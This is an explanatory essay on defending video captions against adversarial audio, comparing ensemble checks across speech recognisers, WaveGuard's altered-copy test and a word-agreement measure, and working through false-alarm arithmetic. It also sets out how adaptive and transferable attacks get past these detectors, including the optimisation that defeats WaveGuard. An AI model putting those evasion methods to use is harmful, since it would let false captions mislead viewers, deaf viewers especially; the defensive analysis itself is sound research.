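The ensemble check comes from a software engineering method in which independent teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and a disagreement reveals a fault. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) applied it to speech in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. They treated one version of DeepSpeech as the target and ran a slightly later version, Google's service and Amazon Transcribe alongside it.

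Their software converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of the same sound match. It then gives the target's transcript a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to each of the others, and a classifier uses the scores to decide whether the sound is an attack. In one example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attack makes the target transcribe it as "A sight for sore eyes". A later version of DeepSpeech output "I wish you live", and Google's and Amazon's recognisers transcribed the sentence correctly.

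The group tested the method on 2,400 ordinary audiobook clips and 2,400 attack sounds. With all three extra recognisers, it classified 99.88% of the 4,800 sounds correctly, raised false alarms on 0.04% of the ordinary clips and missed 0.21% of the attacks. One good extra recogniser was enough for about 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 80% when the group used one that often got ordinary speech wrong.

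Zeng and colleagues expect the check to fail if the attacker's phrase closely resembles what the speaker said. That is a serious gap for captions, since changing "denied" to "allowed" leaves the rest of a bank's sentence intact. A check on a whole video would also almost certainly miss a prefix that adds "Next week's meeting is cancelled" to a 1,500-word transcript, because it changes only about 0.3% of the words. The software would have to compare short passages instead.

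### Why perturbations tend to split recognisers

A perturbation exploits details of one model that another model doesn't share. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) reports an extreme case, with recognisers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. None of the thousands of attack sounds transferred, and the target phrase wasn't even among the second recogniser's ten most probable transcripts. The sounds also failed to transfer between models trained with the same seed, because other sources of randomness remained.

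*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that explanation. Its authors suspect that the perturbations were overfitted to DeepSpeech, and that a more robust perturbation would transfer even between dissimilar models.

Later attacks partly support this. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) also attributes poor transfer to overfitting to a single model, and its attack succeeded on commercial services without querying them. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) reports better transfer on two commercial services and one open recogniser. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes AudioShield, a privacy tool that stops speech services from transcribing private conversations. One fixed perturbation worked well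 on all four commercial services tested, while three rival methods each worked well on only some of them.

An attack can transfer in this sense and still fail to defeat an ensemble check. If one service writes "the cat sat" as "a catch at" and another writes "that's it", both are wrong, but they disagree, so the software flags the clip. To pass, the sound has to make every recogniser write much the same wrong text. Liao and colleagues' attack caused errors on Whisper and on two CTC recognisers, but the errors probably weren't identical, so an ensemble check would probably flag it too. Nobody appears to have tested any of these newer attacks against a check like Zeng and colleagues'.

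That group had no sounds that fooled several recognisers in the same way, so it simulated the similarity scores that such sounds would produce. A detector trained on ordinary attacks caught 99.83% of the simulated attacks that fooled the target and one other recogniser, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled the target and two others. Training on the simulated attacks raised accuracy to 97.22%, but false alarms rose to 3.47%. The method still needs at least one recogniser that the attack doesn't fool.

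Little later work appears to build on this idea. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still cites this check as its example of using several models to verify a transcript. Research on transfer has also concentrated on attacks that only cause errors. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which tries to stop attacks from transferring to recognisers adapted from a public model, does not test attacks meant to produce a chosen phrase.

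### Comparing altered copies of one sound

Running a second recogniser on every upload is expensive, and a platform may have only one that works well. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) instead runs a single recogniser on both the original sound and an altered copy. The two transcripts should be nearly the same for ordinary speech but not for an attack sound. The software raises an alarm if the share of characters that differ passes a threshold.

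The tests covered five alterations, 100 short recordings and four kinds of attack, and the check classified between 83% and 100% of the sounds correctly. The lowest figures were for a universal noise that only causes errors. Attacks that insert a chosen phrase were easier to catch because altering the sound usually removed the phrase. In one case the recogniser wrote "browse to evil dot com" for the attacked recording, but almost exactly what the speaker had said for a copy with fewer bits per sample.

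Hussain and colleagues then built an adaptive attack. Write g for the alteration and, as before, x for the original sound, d for the perturbation and T for the target phrase. The attacker looks for a d that will

minimise loss(x + d, T) + loss(g(x + d), T), with a cap on the loudness of d

so that the recogniser writes the phrase for both copies. Half of the test sounds were attacks, so a detection accuracy of 50% is no better than tossing a coin:

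| Alteration | Attacker unaware of the check | Adaptive attacker, moderate cap | Adaptive attacker, loud perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling and restoring | 100% | 50% | Not needed |
| Fewer bits per sample | 98.5% | 50% | Not needed |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | Not needed |
| Rebuilding from a Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | 50% |
| Rebuilding from a model of the vocal tract | 100% | 86% | 50% |

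An attacker could beat either of the last two checks only with a perturbation loud enough for viewers to hear, 15 to 17 decibels below the speech. With no check, a perturbation 45 decibels below the speech was enough. The simple filters therefore give almost no protection against an attacker who knows about them, while rebuilding the speech at least forces the attacker to add audible noise.

Noise matters less to an attacker using ALIF, because its sounds are already strange. ALIF also generates its audio from a spectrogram, so rebuilding the sound from a spectrogram would probably preserve most of what makes the recogniser write the phrase. The best alteration in the table could therefore be one of the weaker ones against ALIF. This is an inference, because Hussain and colleagues tested only perturbations added to real speech.

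A related check transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. It looked promising until other researchers designed attacks that fooled it every time.

### Mutual agreement

All of these checks need a measure of how far two transcripts agree. Ramesh and colleagues used a simple one, mutual agreement, in their 2022 study of children's videos. They take every distinct word that appears in either transcript and find the share that appears the same number of times in both:

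mutual agreement = words with equal counts / distinct words in either transcript

Suppose one recogniser writes "chop the onion and fry the onion" and another writes "chop the onion and fry the union". Of the six distinct words, "chop", "the", "and" and "fry" appear equally often in both transcripts. "Onion" appears twice in the first and once in the second, and "union" appears only in the second. The mutual agreement is therefore 4/6, or 67%, although the transcripts differ by one word in seven.

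The measure penalises small differences heavily but ignores word order, so it treats "Don't add salt, add pepper" and "don't add pepper, add salt" as identical. A false caption that only rearranged the spoken words would pass, though the speech would rarely contain the words an attacker needed.

Ramesh and colleagues used the measure to check the general quality of their transcripts, not to detect attacks. The YouTube and Amazon Transcribe transcripts scored above 50% agreement for just over 42% of the videos. An ensemble check that required more than 50% agreement would therefore have flagged about 4,000 videos, well over half of the total, with no attacker involved. Zeng and colleagues had almost no false alarms, but they tested audiobook clips, which are much easier because one person reads clearly and there is no music.

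A better measure and shorter passages would reduce the number of flags, but recognisers will always disagree on songs, baby talk and made-up names. Some of that disagreement is useful. When Mei and colleagues compared six services, only Whisper invented sentences, so comparing its output with that of any of the other five could have revealed the invented sentences.

### When every recogniser writes the same phrase

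Degraded speech is harder for an ensemble check to catch than an added perturbation. The recording still contains speech, and the cues that let one recogniser transcribe the phrase may well be enough for the others. If they all transcribe it, their agreement proves only that the phrase is in the sound, not that a viewer could hear it.

The best evidence for this is Wang, Yan and colleagues' 2023 retest of the degraded commands first published in 2016. Their results imply that all three services transcribed at least eight of the ten commands correctly, so an ensemble check would have passed them. However, people could probably understand part of those sounds.

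ALIF falls somewhere in between, and Cheng and colleagues' extra test of 20 commands gives a rough idea of where. In the single-query version, 13 of the 20 commands worked on at least one of the four services. Six worked on more than one, and "sing me happy birthday" worked on three, but none worked on all four. This suggests that recognisers disagree quite often on heavily distorted ALIF sounds, but the evidence is weak because the published results don't show whether each service received the same sound file.

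A high-pass filter stopped 38 of the 44 sounds, so comparing each sound with a filtered copy would have shown a change in most of them, although the change might have been too small to pass the threshold. An attacker could distort the phrase less, which would bring the recognisers back into agreement but let more viewers understand it. The strength of this defence depends on whether some level of distortion hides the phrase from people and still works on every recogniser.

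A fairly cheap experiment could settle this. Researchers would build ALIF sounds against one service at several levels of distortion, then submit the same files to the other services and a few open recognisers. For comparison, they would do the same with perturbations added to ordinary speech. Some native speakers would hear the distorted sounds with the caption on the screen, some would hear them without it, and others would hear undistorted versions. The ensemble check would miss this kind of attack if most services still transcribed the phrase at a level of distortion where few listeners could understand it, but would work if the services disagreed before that level. Placing the sounds in real soundtracks, with music and other speech, would make the result more relevant to video.

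If the check fails, a platform would need software that estimates whether people can understand a passage and flags any that are barely intelligible but captioned with high confidence. Such software would also flag a lot of badly recorded real speech.

### A million uploads

Even an accurate check would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose people upload one million videos, 100 of which contain an attack. The check catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other videos.

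One percent of 999,900 is 9,999, so the check flags 10,089 videos in total. Only 90 of those, or 0.9%, contain an attack. A moderator would go through about 111 harmless videos for each real one. The false alarm rate matters far more than the share of attacks caught:

| False alarm rate | Harmless videos flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04%, as on Zeng and colleagues' audiobook clips | 400 | 18% |
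| 1%, illustrative | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 3.47%, as in their simulation of transferable attacks | 34,697 | 0.3% |

Detecting all 100 attacks instead of 90 would hardly change the last column. No such attack is on record, so the true number could be close to zero, and nearly every flag would then be false.

The amount of work also depends on whether the software flags whole videos or short passages. Playing 10,089 ten-minute videos would take about 1,680 hours. If the software flagged a 15-second passage in each, listening to the passages would take 42 hours. That might be manageable for a large platform, although someone would still have to correct the text.

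Sending the flags to uploaders would be cheaper, and honest creators would probably be glad to hear that two recognisers disagreed about a sentence, but hostile ones would ignore the message. The platform could hide the disputed caption until someone confirmed it, though at a 1% false alarm rate deaf viewers would lose text, much of it correct, from thousands of harmless videos.
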